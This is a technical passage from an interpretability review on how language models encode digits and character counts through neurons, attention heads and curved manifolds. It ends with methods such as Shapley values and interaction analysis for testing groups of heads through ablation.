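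So several neurons jointly produce even a single digit of the answer. This is quite close to the earlier hypothetical case in which one head writes whether a digit is odd or even and another writes its remainder when divided by 5, except that here the components are MLP neurons instead of heads.

The three circles in the table determine the units digit but not the tens digit, because 2, 12, 22 and 32 all leave the same remainders. The period-20 neurons also fire strongly for this prompt, which rules out 12 and 32 but not 2. The neurons with periods 50 and 100 are almost inactive, so the known neurons don't explain why the model should answer 22:00 rather than 02:00.

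Feucht and colleagues suspect that their threshold missed some neurons with large periods. When they kept only the 28 neurons, most of the errors were in sums of two large numbers, as we would expect if information about the tens or hundreds were missing.

#### Why an MLP can do this

Llama's MLPs are gated, which means that each neuron multiplies two readings of its input $h$:

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(g_i \cdot h)\,(u_i \cdot h)$$

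SiLU is a smooth function that mostly passes positive values and suppresses negative ones. In the hours task, the first factor of one period-5 neuron responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5. Its second factor responds when the number of added hours leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. Their product depends on both numbers jointly, as the Clock algorithm requires.

In the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons meet Feucht and colleagues' criterion for dividing the inputs between their two factors in this way. In plain addition, none do, and both factors respond to both numbers. This agrees with the evidence that the operands are already partly combined in plain addition.

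#### Steering the sum

Feucht and colleagues also trained probes to find the circles in ordinary additions, then used the probes in all four tasks to change the sum. If the model is computing "four months after March" and the edit changes the sum from 7 to 6, the model should answer June instead of July. On average, the edits had the intended effect.

But the researchers had to make the circles ten times their natural size, and the results varied a lot between prompts. Steering worked well for "seven months after January" and mostly failed for "three months after January". *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account from Goodfire, where several of the researchers work, calls their story "compelling, but incomplete" because of the large magnitudes.

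Edits this strong may push the model into states that it never reaches on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examines this general problem with such interventions. Other information in the residual stream probably outweighs an edit of natural size. The ablations are better evidence that the 28 neurons matter in normal use, although zeroing neurons isn't entirely natural either.

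### Separate neurons for units, tens and hundreds

Neurons can also be grouped by digit position rather than by period. In a 2025 study of digit-by-digit arithmetic, Baeumel and colleagues scored each MLP neuron separately for the units, tens and hundreds. A neuron scores highly for the units if it responds similarly to sums with the same two units digits, such as 157 + 431 and 237 + 361, and differently to other sums. The table shows how often patching a group of high-scoring neurons from one sum into another changed only the intended digit of the answer.

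| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

The patches were fairly specific but somewhat disruptive. In Llama 3 8B, patching the units neurons reduced the probability of the original answer by an average of 79 percentage points. The intended answer gained 31 points, and other combinations of digits from the two answers gained 18. The remaining 30 points went to outputs that don't combine digits from the two answers.

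The groups are also very large. In Llama 3 8B, together they included about 60% of the neurons in a layer on average, far more than the 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B. These results may be compatible, because the scores measure how sensitive a neuron is to certain digits, not how much it contributes to the answer. Many neurons in the groups may respond to digits but do little of the addition.

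The two accounts do agree about carries. Baeumel and colleagues patched the units neurons from 347 + 415 = 762, which has a carry, into 347 + 231 = 578, which doesn't. The probability of 572 rose much more than that of 582, so the patch mostly changed the units digit without adding the carry to the tens digit. We would expect this from circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, which determine the units digit but contain no information about a carry. A useful next step would be to check whether the units neurons are mostly the ones with short periods.

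In Gemma 2 9B, which writes one digit at a time, Baeumel and colleagues found no neurons that met their threshold for the units digit while the model produced the first digit of a three-digit answer. Neurons for the tens digit were common in layers 28 to 31 and then became much rarer. These tens neurons may help the model decide whether the first digit needs a carry.

*The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu et al., 2026) studied this kind of digit-by-digit output in Qwen3-4B, using sums of three ten-digit numbers. In the last layer, activations formed ten clusters, one for each output digit. This is almost inevitable, since the model's next token is computed from that layer. More surprisingly, each cluster was split by the carry, so a 3 with no carry had a different representation from a 3 that included a carry of 1.

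Wen and colleagues think the model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity and then rounds it down. For the tens digit of 47 + 38, that quantity would be (7 + 8)/10 = 1.5, which gives a carry of 1. For 47 + 42 it would be 0.9, and a small error could push it over 1 and change the answer from 89 to 99. In their data, errors were mostly off by one and lay in the gaps between clusters.

None of this shows what individual heads do. Baeumel and colleagues explicitly left attention heads out of their analysis, and Wen and colleagues' clusters describe the whole residual stream.

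### Where an answer digit comes from

The division of labor between attention heads, which move information, and MLPs, which compute with it, also appears in other models. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, decoded the residual stream of GPT-NeoX-20B after each attention and MLP sublayer. Each operand became the top prediction after some attention sublayer in 45–49% of additions, but neither operand was ever among the top predictions after an MLP. They found no such division in GPT-2 XL, which is very bad at arithmetic. *Assign and Add* (2026) reports a clearer case in a small transformer trained on modular addition. In the second layer, the equals sign attends strongly to both numbers, and the MLP that follows is critical for computing their sum.

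The details are less general. The 20 heads and their roles come from GPT-J alone, the near one-to-one match between heads and operands from Llama 3 8B, and the 28 neurons from Llama 3.1 8B. Evidence for the helix at the number's own token comes from three models, and evidence for the neurons for separate digit places comes from four. Most of this work uses sums small enough for the answer to fit in one token, so the findings may not apply to models that write one digit at a time.

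The division between fetching operands and computing the sum isn't absolute. The four mixed heads in GPT-J may help compute the sum, and a successor head can compute a new digit when there is only one input. But for addition, researchers who search only the heads are likely to find those that fetch the operands and miss the component that computes the answer.

It could even identify the wrong component. The five heads that write GPT-J's answer take their input from earlier MLPs, so they pass on a result that already exists. In Llama 3 8B, Mamidanna and colleagues found only two heads, L28H18 and L26H3, whose outputs consistently pointed to the correct answer.

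*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) describes two heads with the same labels. When each head's output is decoded alone, the correct answer ranks first for 22% of prompts with one head and 16% with the other. But both heads attend mostly to the token that marks the start of the text rather than to the operands, and removing either one left accuracy at 100%. Someone looking for the source of the 8 in 85 could easily settle on one of these heads, even though the model gets the sum right without it.

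## How heads jointly build a curved representation

In the addition studies, attention heads mostly fetch numbers that other parts of the model have already encoded. The most detailed account of heads building a representation together concerns a different quantity, the number of characters in the current line of text. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Wes Gurnee, Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed model from 2024, tracks this number.

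A character count, such as 47, is a position in a line of text that may contain no numbers, so this case is not directly about digits. But it shows how several heads can produce something that none of them produces alone, and there is an argument for why one head would not be enough. That argument might apply to digits too.

### The line-breaking task

Emails, source code and court rulings often have lines of a fixed maximum width. To predict where such a line ends, a model needs the number of characters already in the line, the maximum width and the length of the next word. None of these numbers is explicit in the tokens it receives.

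In one test prompt, lines have at most 50 characters, and the current line is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42. The next word is "aluminum", which needs 10 characters with its space and full stop. Only 8 remain, so Claude predicts a line break. When the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits, and Claude writes it.

For a larger test, Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Claude predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability.

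They then averaged Claude's activations in an early layer over all tokens with the same character count, which gave 150 average vectors. Six directions capture 95% of the variance among these averages. The averages form a curve, called the character count manifold, which resembles a helix in the three strongest directions and twists further in the other three. The curve is close to a set of Fourier features, since sines and cosines explain at most 10% less of the variance than the same number of best-fitting directions.

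Storing 150 counts along a curve in several dimensions keeps neighbouring counts apart without making any vector much longer than the others. On a straight line, either neighbouring counts would lie very close together, so that noise blurs them, or high counts would need very long vectors. Long vectors don't help much, because the model's normalisation steps rescale them.

Two experiments show that Claude uses the curve. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the curve's main directions from one early layer, Claude's loss rose a lot if the next token was a line break and hardly at all otherwise. They also edited the count in the aluminum prompt by subtracting the average vector for 42 and adding the average vector for another count. Editing only the six dimensions was enough to change whether Claude predicted a line break. Both experiments act on the residual stream after the heads' outputs have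 joined it, so they don't show which heads matter.

### How straight outputs add up to a curve

Attention heads affect the count representation about four times as much as MLPs do, so the analysis focuses on heads. Five heads in the first layer contribute most of the early representation. As the count grows, each head's average output moves almost entirely along a straight line, but the sum of their outputs follows a curve.

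The straight lines follow from how the heads attend. Each attends to the last line break at first and then gradually shifts its attention to the tokens after it. Let $n$ be the line break's vector, and treat all ordinary tokens as one average vector $w$. If head $h$ gives the line break a share $a_h(c)$ of its attention at count $c$, its average output is

$$W^h w + a_h(c)\, W^h (n - w)$$

where $W^h$ is the head's OV circuit. Only $a_h(c)$ depends on the count, so the output slides along the fixed direction $W^h(n-w)$.

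The head L0H1, for example, attends to the line break for about the first four tokens of a line, while its output favours character counts from 5 to 20. By the time it ignores the line break completely, at least eight or so tokens have passed. At about five characters each, that makes 40, which is the count it then favours. It also corrects for word length, favouring counts from 10 to 35 if the recent tokens are short and counts above 40 if they are long. But it cannot distinguish 60 from 100 well. Other heads stop attending to the line break later in the line, so they cover that range.

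Two heads are enough to show how such outputs make a curve. Suppose that, apart from constants, they write $f_1(c)\,u_1$ and $f_2(c)\,u_2$, where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are perpendicular directions. Head 1's output changes over the first 40 characters and then stays constant, while Head 2's changes only over the next 40.

| Count | $f_1$ | $f_2$ | Position of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5 | 0 | (0.5, 0) |
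| 40 | 1 | 0 | (1, 0) |
| 60 | 1 | 0.5 | (1, 0.5) |
| 80 | 1 | 1 | (1, 1) |

Head 1 writes the same output for 40, 60 and 80, and head 2 writes the same output for 20 and 40, but their sum is different for all four counts. As the count increases, the sum moves along $u_1$, turns a corner at 40 and continues along $u_2$. If the two heads' outputs changed over overlapping ranges of counts, the corner would be rounded.

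The corner exists only because the heads respond differently. If both had the same function $f$, their sum would be $f(c)(u_1 + u_2)$, which is a straight line. The sum of any number of heads that carry full copies of the same straight code is therefore also straight. A curved sum of straight outputs suggests that each head carries only part of the information.

Five straight outputs span at most five dimensions, so they can't account for the whole six-dimensional curve. Some of the rest presumably comes from the second layer, whose heads read the rough count from the first and refine it. Gurnee and colleagues added up the heads' outputs, took the count whose probe responded most strongly and compared it with the true count. The five first-layer heads reach an $R^2$ of 0.93, and 11 heads from the first two layers reach 0.97. If counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, the typical error would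 be about 11 characters for the five heads and between 7 and 8 for the eleven.

A single head can, in principle, count the characters in a line. Gurnee and colleagues describe a hypothetical head that gives every token since the line break the same small share of attention, say 2%, and leaves the rest on the line break. If the head writes nothing for the line break and, for every other token, a vector proportional to that token's length, its output grows in proportion to the character count, for lines of up to 50 tokens. But this output lies on a straight line, which limits its resolution. The case for using several heads is therefore that they can represent the count more precisely.

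Some evidence also suggests that these heads matter in normal use. In a listing of the differences between two versions of a program, the string "@@" marks a new starting point for a line, and some of the counting heads attend to it there. Inserting it into the aluminum prompt drew attention away from the line break and disrupted the prediction. Gurnee and colleagues then tried 180 two-character strings. Most had a moderate effect and left the line break as the top prediction. Strings that drew more of the heads' attention away from the line break also tended to change the prediction more. This correlation connects the heads to the behaviour, although an odd string could also affect the model in other ways.

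### Boundary heads

Claude also has to compare the count with the line width, which it represents on a similar curve at the line-break tokens. *Boundary heads* make this comparison with their QK circuits. In the residual stream, the vectors for a count and an equal width are only weakly aligned, with a cosine similarity of about 0.25 at most. A boundary head's QK circuit rotates the two curves so that each count lines up almost perfectly with a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full, whatever the width.

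The output of a single boundary head is an ambiguous measure of how many characters remain. One head's output is nearly the same for 5 characters as for 17. Three heads in the same layer have different offsets, and their outputs change most over different ranges of the remaining count.

| Head | Characters remaining where its output changes most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0–10 and 15–20 |
| 1 | 10–20 |
| 2 | 5–15 |

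Each head's output is again almost one-dimensional, but their sum traces a curve in two dimensions and spaces the values evenly. Those two dimensions account for 92% of the variance. Removing them mainly damaged line-break prediction, and editing them changed whether Claude broke the line before "aluminum".

Gurnee and colleagues found one boundary head, predicted from the geometry that there had to be others, and then found them. A confirmed prediction like this is more convincing than an explanation that fits heads the researchers already knew about.

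### Why one head adds little curvature

If the attention shares are fixed, a head's output is linear in what it attends to, and a linear map turns a straight line into a straight line. Any curvature in the output must therefore come from the inputs or from how the attention shares change.

*Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025), a study of the vision model DINO, offers a geometric way to picture how heads jointly build a curved representation. Because attention shares are positive and add up to 1, a head's output lies in the convex hull of its value vectors, the smallest convex shape that contains them. For two vectors, this is the segment between them. The sum of several heads' outputs lies in the Minkowski sum of their hulls, the set of all sums with one point from each hull. Two segments in different directions give a parallelogram, which can contain a curved path.

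A single head's output can also follow a bent path if the head attends to three or more distinct tokens in turn. If its attention moves from token A to token B and then to token C as the count grows, its output moves along two sides of a triangle, turning at B. In ordinary prose, the line break is the only token that reliably occurs at the same point in every line, and the other words average out. This would explain why Claude's first-layer heads write nearly straight lines, though the straightness would then be due to the text as much as to attention.

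MLPs could also curve the representation, because they are non-linear. The argument therefore holds for Claude's count only to the extent that MLPs contribute little to it.

*Gating Enables Curvature* (2026) proves a related theorem, that standard attention can produce only flat geometries and that multiplying its output by a gate allows curved ones. The theorem concerns intrinsic curvature, which distinguishes a sphere from a sheet of paper. A one-dimensional curve has no intrinsic curvature, no matter how much it twists in the space around it, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to the count manifold. Gates may still matter, because a head is no longer restricted to a straight line if a gate multiplies its output by something that varies with the count.

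### Digits may already lie on a ring

The model has to accumulate a character count from many tokens because no single token contains it. The argument has different implications for digits, since a digit is present at its own token.

Suppose that the vectors of the ten digits lie on a ring before a head reads them. Ignoring any other information at the token, the vector for digit $d$ is

$$x_d = m + \cos(36d)^\circ\, a + \sin(36d)^\circ\, b$$

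where $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular unit vectors and $m$ is the centre. Now take a head with the OV circuit $W = u_1 a^\top + u_2 b^\top$, which has rank two. If the head attends only to the digit, it writes

$$W x_d = W m + \cos(36d)^\circ\, u_1 + \sin(36d)^\circ\, u_2$$

This is the whole ring in new directions. It has the same form as the sum of the two counting heads' outputs, $f_1 u_1 + f_2 u_2$, but one head produces both terms because the digit's vector already contains the cosine and the sine. The head copies the existing curvature without adding any.

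Claude's second-layer counting heads do something similar. Each head's output is a curve rather than a straight line because the first layer has already curved its input.

The head can copy a digit without giving it all of its attention. If the head gives 60% of its attention to the digit and the rest to tokens that never change, the ring shrinks to 60% of its size but all ten digits remain distinct. But if the head splits its attention equally between two digits, the ring part of its output is the midpoint between their positions on the ring. The pairs 0 and 5, 1 and 6, and 2 and 7 all have their midpoint at the centre, so the ring part of the output is the same for all three.

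A head's rank affects its precision on digits, as it did for counting. A rank-one head can write only the projection of the ring onto a line. At best, the ten projected points are all different, but the closest two are about 0.13 apart, compared with 0.62 for neighbours on a ring of radius 1. A probe on such a head could read every digit when there is almost no noise, but a little noise could make it confuse several of them. Two rank-one heads that write along different directions could restore the ring together. The geometry therefore allows heads to cooperate on digits but doesn't require it.

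The rank needed is small compared with a head's 64 or 128 dimensions. For a token such as 47 in Llama 3, copying one ring for the tens digit and one for the units digit takes rank four. This fits the finding that one head per operand moved whole two-digit numbers in Llama 3 8B.

Digits can also form other shapes. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) describes a small model trained to multiply, in which the ten digits are the corners of a pentagonal prism, with the even digits on one pentagon and the odd digits on the other. A head would need rank three to copy the prism. The prism appears in the model's final hidden states, so it represents digits that the model is about to write. A model that was trained in the ordinary way, and mostly failed at multiplication, showed no obvious pattern.

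Fu and colleagues got near-perfect readings from number embeddings, but this doesn't prove that the digits form a clean ring at the input. A head doesn't need a clean ring, because a suitable linear map will preserve any linear code that keeps the ten digits apart at the token.

The curvature argument suggests that several heads work together on quantities that a model has to accumulate, but it leaves open whether a single head copies digits. Training might spread the copying over several heads, for redundancy or because each head also has other functions.

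In models with one token per digit, a digit's place in a number resembles a character count because no single token contains it. If heads cooperate anywhere in encoding digits, they seem more likely to do so for a digit's place than for its identity.

### Four other ordered quantities

In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) tested whether the geometry of character counts also appears in other tasks. They studied Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3-4B on bracket nesting depth, Python indentation, positions in tables and the size of numbers.

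For each value of a quantity, such as each level of indentation, they averaged the activations of all tokens with that value. Then they passed the averages through the query matrix of each head, which is half of the QK circuit, and computed three scores:

- The *twist* score is 1 minus the correlation between the distances among the averages before the query matrix and the distances after it. A score of 0 means that the head preserves the arrangement up to scale.
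- The *alignment* score is the share of the variance among the transformed averages that lies along a single direction.
- The *ordinality* score measures whether the values appear in the right order along that direction. It is the absolute rank correlation between the two orders, so 1 is perfect.

The table shows how many directions the averages need for 90% of their variance and the highest twist score of any head.

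| Quantity | Directions needed | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 1 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Indentation | 2–3 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Table row | 1–4 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| Order of magnitude | 4–5 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.72 |

In Qwen3-4B, the heads that twist indentation most keep its levels roughly in order, with ordinality scores of at least 0.77, while those that twist order of magnitude most do not, scoring at most 0.23. Bassi and Tomar conclude that numeric magnitude has no coherent manifold, although a linear probe can partly read it.

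This result is consistent with a digit manifold. Magnitude here means the order of magnitude, $\lfloor \log_{10} n \rfloor$, which is 1 for every number from 10 to 99. Averaging over all of these numbers cancels most of the information about individual digits, so even a perfect ring of ten digits would leave almost no trace in this analysis.

Even for order of magnitude, the result may depend on the set-up. These models read numbers digit by digit, so at the 4 in 4,700 they can't determine how many digits will follow. If the averages include tokens like this 4, they mix positions where the number's size can be determined with positions where it can't. However, Cacioli found clear logarithmic structure in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B.

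Relying on class averages is a more general weakness, because an average can fall where no token's activation does. If half the tokens at some level of indentation had an activation of +10 in one direction and the other half had −10, the average would be 0. The LSTM that Fu and colleagues trained shows how badly averages can mislead for digits. Its averages for different units digits were further apart than the transformer's, but its best ratio of variance between digits to variance within them was about a hundred times smaller, so probes did no better than chance. Bassi and Tomar acknowledge that their method describes only the averages.

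In the bracket result for Gemma 2 2B, the average for depth 0 has its own direction, while the averages for depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical. One outlier among eleven points will put most of the variance on one direction even if the other points have no order. The bracket-depth probe was right on at least 99% of its training tokens but only 53–57% of new ones. Averages with over 90% of their variance along one direction also lie close to a straight line, unlike the six-dimensional curve in Claude.

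The ordinality scores are also based on few data points. Indentation has only six levels, and a random order of six values scores 0.77 or more about one time in ten. Several heads reached this score, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but the heads all start from similar averages, so they aren't independent tests.

For the question of one head or many, the larger limitation is that all three scores concern queries, which determine where a head attends, so they don't measure what a head writes. Bassi and Tomar infer that heads construct the manifolds for indentation and table rows because the averages become more aligned in later layers, but MLPs could also cause that. Their causal test swapped activations in the main directions of the averages and measured how much a probe's accuracy fell. A large fall is almost inevitable when the probe reads those same directions, so it doesn't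 show that the model uses them.

### The counting result in open models

The character count manifold itself has replicated well in open models. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters per line and looked for the count in several model families.

| Model | Correct line breaks | Layer where a linear probe reads the count best | $R^2$ there | Variance of the averages in three directions |
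|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 78% | 11 | 0.87 | 94% |
| Qwen3 8B | 63% | 5 | 0.85 | 95% |
| Pythia 410M | 64% | 6 | 0.72 | 97% |
| GPT-2 | 12–20% (all sizes) | 6 | 0.36 | 79% |

Pythia 410M is far better at the task than the largest GPT-2, even though that model has several times as many parameters. T-Tech attributes the difference to training data, since some models probably saw more text with fixed line widths.

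The curve makes about one full turn over a line of text. The lines were 150 characters wide, and the curve's fitted period is close to 155 characters in the three stronger models where the researchers measured it. The period therefore seems to depend on the range of counts, unlike the period of ten for digits, which comes from the number system.

Unlike in Claude, the best layer in the open models was never among the first two, and in Gemma 3 4B it was layer 18. Many more heads and MLPs could have contributed by then, so it isn't safe to assume that five first-layer heads build most of the representation in these models. T-Tech did not test individual heads.

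Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied the count in Llama 3.1 8B in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* and partly answered the objection about averages. They fitted an ideal helix to the activations of individual tokens at layer 5, and it explained 69% of the variance in the directions they examined. Individual tokens therefore lie near the curve, though with considerable scatter. Removing the curve's three main directions sharply increased the model's errors in placing line breaks, while removing three random directions had little effect.

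Todd and colleagues also trained the model to bring its activations closer to the ideal helix, without training it on the correct line breaks. The average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, while ordinary training on line breaks reduced it to 4.6. But when they copied only the improved helix into the original model, the error fell only to 12.9. The training must have changed something else that matters, so the clean three-dimensional curve is part of how Llama keeps count but probably not all of it.

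Neither study examines what individual heads write. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) provide the closest open-model evidence on this in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*. They asked Llama 3.1 70B for sentences of an exact length, such as ten words ending in "telescope". They found by patching activations that the model last uses the target length at the token "-word" in layer 18. Only three heads in that layer wrote a noticeable amount of information from that token to later ones. One was most active relatively early in the sentence, another from the middle onwards, and the third just before the end.

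These *countdown heads* work much like Claude's boundary heads. The target length and the current position lie on two similar curves, and the heads' QK circuits align them, though one of the three heads pairs early positions with somewhat longer targets. All three share keys and values, as groups of eight heads do in this model, so they read identical information from the "-word" token but differ in when they attend to it and how they write it out. This makes them less independent than three heads in an older design would be.

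The same heads are active near the end of tweets, DNA sequences and table cells, and when the model writes out a number to a given precision. In numbers, they track how many three-digit tokens are left to write, not which digits those tokens contain. Each head's output still changes systematically from one part of a number to the next, so someone searching for a digit head could easily mistake one of these heads for one.

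Dunefsky and colleagues chose the three heads by the size of their outputs, and their patching experiments replaced all the activations at a token rather than the output of any one head. The results show that the three heads respond over different ranges, but not whether the countdown would fail without one of them.

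## Testing a group of heads as a unit

The effect of removing one of the countdown's three heads depends partly on what the other two can do without it, so a researcher has to test the heads in combination. Most published tests of this kind use GPT-2 Small and a task about people's names, so their methods apply to digits better than their findings do.

### Adding up what the heads write

The cheapest test requires no intervention. For a group of heads $G$ and a digit probe $P$, a researcher computes

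$$P \sum_{h \in G} o^h$$

for many prompts and checks whether the results form ten clusters, one for each digit. The researcher then repeats this while building up the group one head at a time. If one head encodes the digit, accuracy should jump when that head joins and barely change afterwards. If the heads write different parts, accuracy should climb in steps, as each new head separates digits that the others ran together. The five-head sum for character counts in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* is an example of this approach.

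The probe should read the sum of the heads' outputs because later components receive only that sum. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) instead placed the outputs of several heads side by side before fitting a probe, which can overstate how much information reaches later components. If one head wrote a digit's position on the ring and another wrote the exact opposite, a side-by-side probe would read the digit perfectly, although the two outputs cancel in the residual stream.

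The astronomy study also found that a head's rank depends heavily on the test. One of the twelve heads in a layer gave the best reading of seven out of eight quantities, but ranked only seventh by the damage from removing it. So a sum that separates all ten digits is a reason to start removing heads, but it can't replace that test.

### Removing heads in every combination

Let $v(S)$ be the fall in the log-probability of the correct answer, in nats, when we remove a set of heads $S$. Here is an invented example with three heads.

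| Heads removed | Damage (nats) |
|---|---|
| A | 0 |
| B | 0 |
| C | 0.2 |
| A and B | 0.6 |
| A and C | 0.2 |
| B and C | 0.2 |
| A, B and C | 0.8 |

Removing the heads one at a time causes damage that sums to only 0.2, a quarter of the damage from removing them together. A researcher who relied only on these single-head tests would keep C and discard the two heads that matter most.

A *leave-one-out* test compares the damage from removing the whole group with the damage from removing all but one of its heads. The difference is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.2 for C. These add up to 1.4, well above the joint damage of 0.8, because the test counts the same 0.6 for both A and B.

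A *cumulative* test removes the heads one after another and records how much the damage increases each time. The increases always sum to 0.8, but the amount attributed to each head can depend on the order. Removing A, then B, then C gives increases of 0, 0.6 and 0.2, so B looks essential and A looks useless. Swapping A and B reverses that conclusion. If the researcher removes C first and then A, the damage stays at 0.2, and they could easily stop before removing B.

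The *Shapley value*, which comes from game theory, averages a head's contribution over all possible orders. For $n$ heads,

$$\phi_h = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \big[ v(P_h^\pi \cup \{h\}) - v(P_h^\pi) \big]$$

where $\pi$ runs over the orders and $P_h^\pi$ is the set of heads that come before $h$. In three of the six orders, B comes before A, and A then adds 0.6. In the other three, A adds nothing, so its value is 0.3. B also gets 0.3, and C gets 0.2 because it adds 0.2 in every order. Shapley values always sum to the joint damage, here 0.8.

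The formula can divide any quantity among the heads, so what its values mean depends on the quantity a study chooses. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) applied it to a separate classifier that takes information about the heads as input. The resulting values show which heads help that classifier, not which ones the language model needs.

Computing exact Shapley values requires measuring the damage for every subset of heads, which is practical for small groups. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* tested all 31 non-empty subsets of five selected heads, which took 45 to 90 minutes per model and type of prompt on one A100 GPU. The 64 heads in layers 15 and 16 of Llama 3 8B have about 18 billion billion subsets, so a researcher has to narrow down the heads first or estimate the values from a random sample of orderings of the heads.

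### Interactions

The full set of results also shows which heads affect each other. Gong and colleagues use a standard formula for the interaction within a set $T$, which in terms of damage is

$$I_T = \sum_{S \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|S|}\, v(S)$$

The interaction between two heads is their joint damage minus their two separate damages. For A and B, this is 0.6 − 0 − 0 = 0.6, and for the other two pairs it is zero. The interaction among all three heads is 0.8 − (0.6 + 0.2 + 0.2) + (0 + 0 + 0.2) = 0. So the joint damage of 0.8 consists of 0.2 from C alone and 0.6 from the interaction between A and B. The Shapley value divides each interaction equally among its members, so A and B get 0.3 each.

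A positive interaction suggests that heads can substitute for each other. A negative one suggests that they depend on each other, as when disabling one head does as much damage as disabling both. For the five heads that Quirke selected for digit prompts in Llama, the interactions add up to −0.086 nats.

Heads can be redundant or cooperate within the same task, which a single score per head would not show. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) examined all 45 pairs among ten heads that help GPT-2 Small name the right person in a sentence. For example, if Mary and John go shopping and John then hands something to someone, the correct answer is Mary. Heads with the same role, such as those that copy the right name, were mostly redundant. The strongest cooperation was between two heads with different roles. One was an induction head, which looks for earlier occurrences of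 the current token, and the other steers the model away from the repeated name.

### Why a Shapley value doesn't show what a head writes

If ablating three heads separately did 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2 nats of damage, with no interactions, they would have the same Shapley values as A, B and C. But A and B back each other up, while these three heads each matter independently. The interactions distinguish the two cases, but they don't show what the heads write. Ablating A and B together could do 0.6 nats of damage whether both carry the units digit or both signal that the answer should be a number.

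Heads that carry different parts of a digit may not interact. Suppose a model gets a digit only from heads A and B, and spreads its probability evenly over the digits that remain possible. If it loses all information about the digit, ten candidates remain and the damage is ln 10, or 2.30 nats.

| What the heads carry | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole digit in A, nothing in B | 2.30 | 0 | 2.30 | 0 |
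| The whole digit in both | 0 | 0 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| Odd or even in A, remainder on division by 5 in B | 0.69 | 1.61 | 2.30 | 0 |

In the last row, two heads jointly encode a digit, but their interaction is zero because removing A leaves two candidates, removing B leaves five, and ln 2 + ln 5 = ln 10. The result also depends on how damage is measured. Removing A lowers accuracy by 50 percentage points, removing B lowers it by 80, and removing both lowers it by 90, so the interaction measured in accuracy is −40. By the rule above, that would suggest that the heads depend on each other, although each one writes its part of the digit independently.

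### Backups and counterweights

Removing heads can also change what the other heads do. In the task with Mary and John, three heads do much of the copying of the right name. When Gong and colleagues removed all three, Mary's lead over John fell only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits. Eight known backup heads had roughly tripled their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. When they held these backups at their original outputs, the lead fell by a further 0.57, for a total drop of 0.85. The three heads therefore matter about three times as much as removing them alone suggests.

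Gong and colleagues look for backups by measuring each head's effect before and after removing a chosen set of primary heads. In the invented example, removing A raises B's effect from 0 to 0.6 and leaves C's at 0.2, so the method identifies B as A's backup without testing every subset. In GPT-2 Small, the method ranked a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score based only on the intact model. They also prove that such scores can fail completely, because a dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant head until other heads are removed.

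The method needs a primary set of heads to start from. For sums in Llama 3 8B, L16H21 and L15H13 are obvious candidates, since they attend to the first and second numbers.

A positive interaction doesn't always mean the information has a second copy. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* gradually changed the signal from one or two key neurons in each of four models that were judging statements true or false. Of 81 later neurons and other directions, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the signal, and 52 of these were *counterweights*, which push more strongly against the verdict when the signal is stronger. A counterweight is already active before the signal is removed, and removing the signal reduces its opposition. In GPT-2 Small's name task, seven of the ten heads the researchers could test behaved this way, which conflicts somewhat with Gong and colleagues' description of dormant backups in the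 same task.

Both mechanisms may operate together. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed, one at a time, ten heads in Pythia 410M that retrieve earlier text. Backup heads contributed more, while heads that normally suppress copying almost stopped doing so.

A spare head that can copy the 7 in 47 would support the idea of several digit heads, while a head that normally suppresses the 7 would not. Removing only that head from the intact model can help distinguish the two cases, because losing an unused spare should change almost nothing, while losing a suppressor should make the correct answer slightly more likely.

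### Zeros, averages and swaps

The size of an interaction between heads depends on what replaces each head's output. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* puts the options on one scale, where +1 is a component's normal signal, −1 is its signal for the opposite answer, and 0 is halfway between. Swapping in the opposite signal disturbs the component twice as much as moving it to 0, which erases its information. Zeroing the output or replacing it with a dataset average can correspond to different points on this scale for different prompts, so two studies that both "removed" a head may have changed its signal by quite different amounts.

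Large disturbances also make the results harder to interpret. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the effect of patching one component includes its interactions with others. In GPT-2's name task, components whose importance depends on others looked either irrelevant or more important than they were. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes that these interaction effects grow with the distance between the original and the patched activations.

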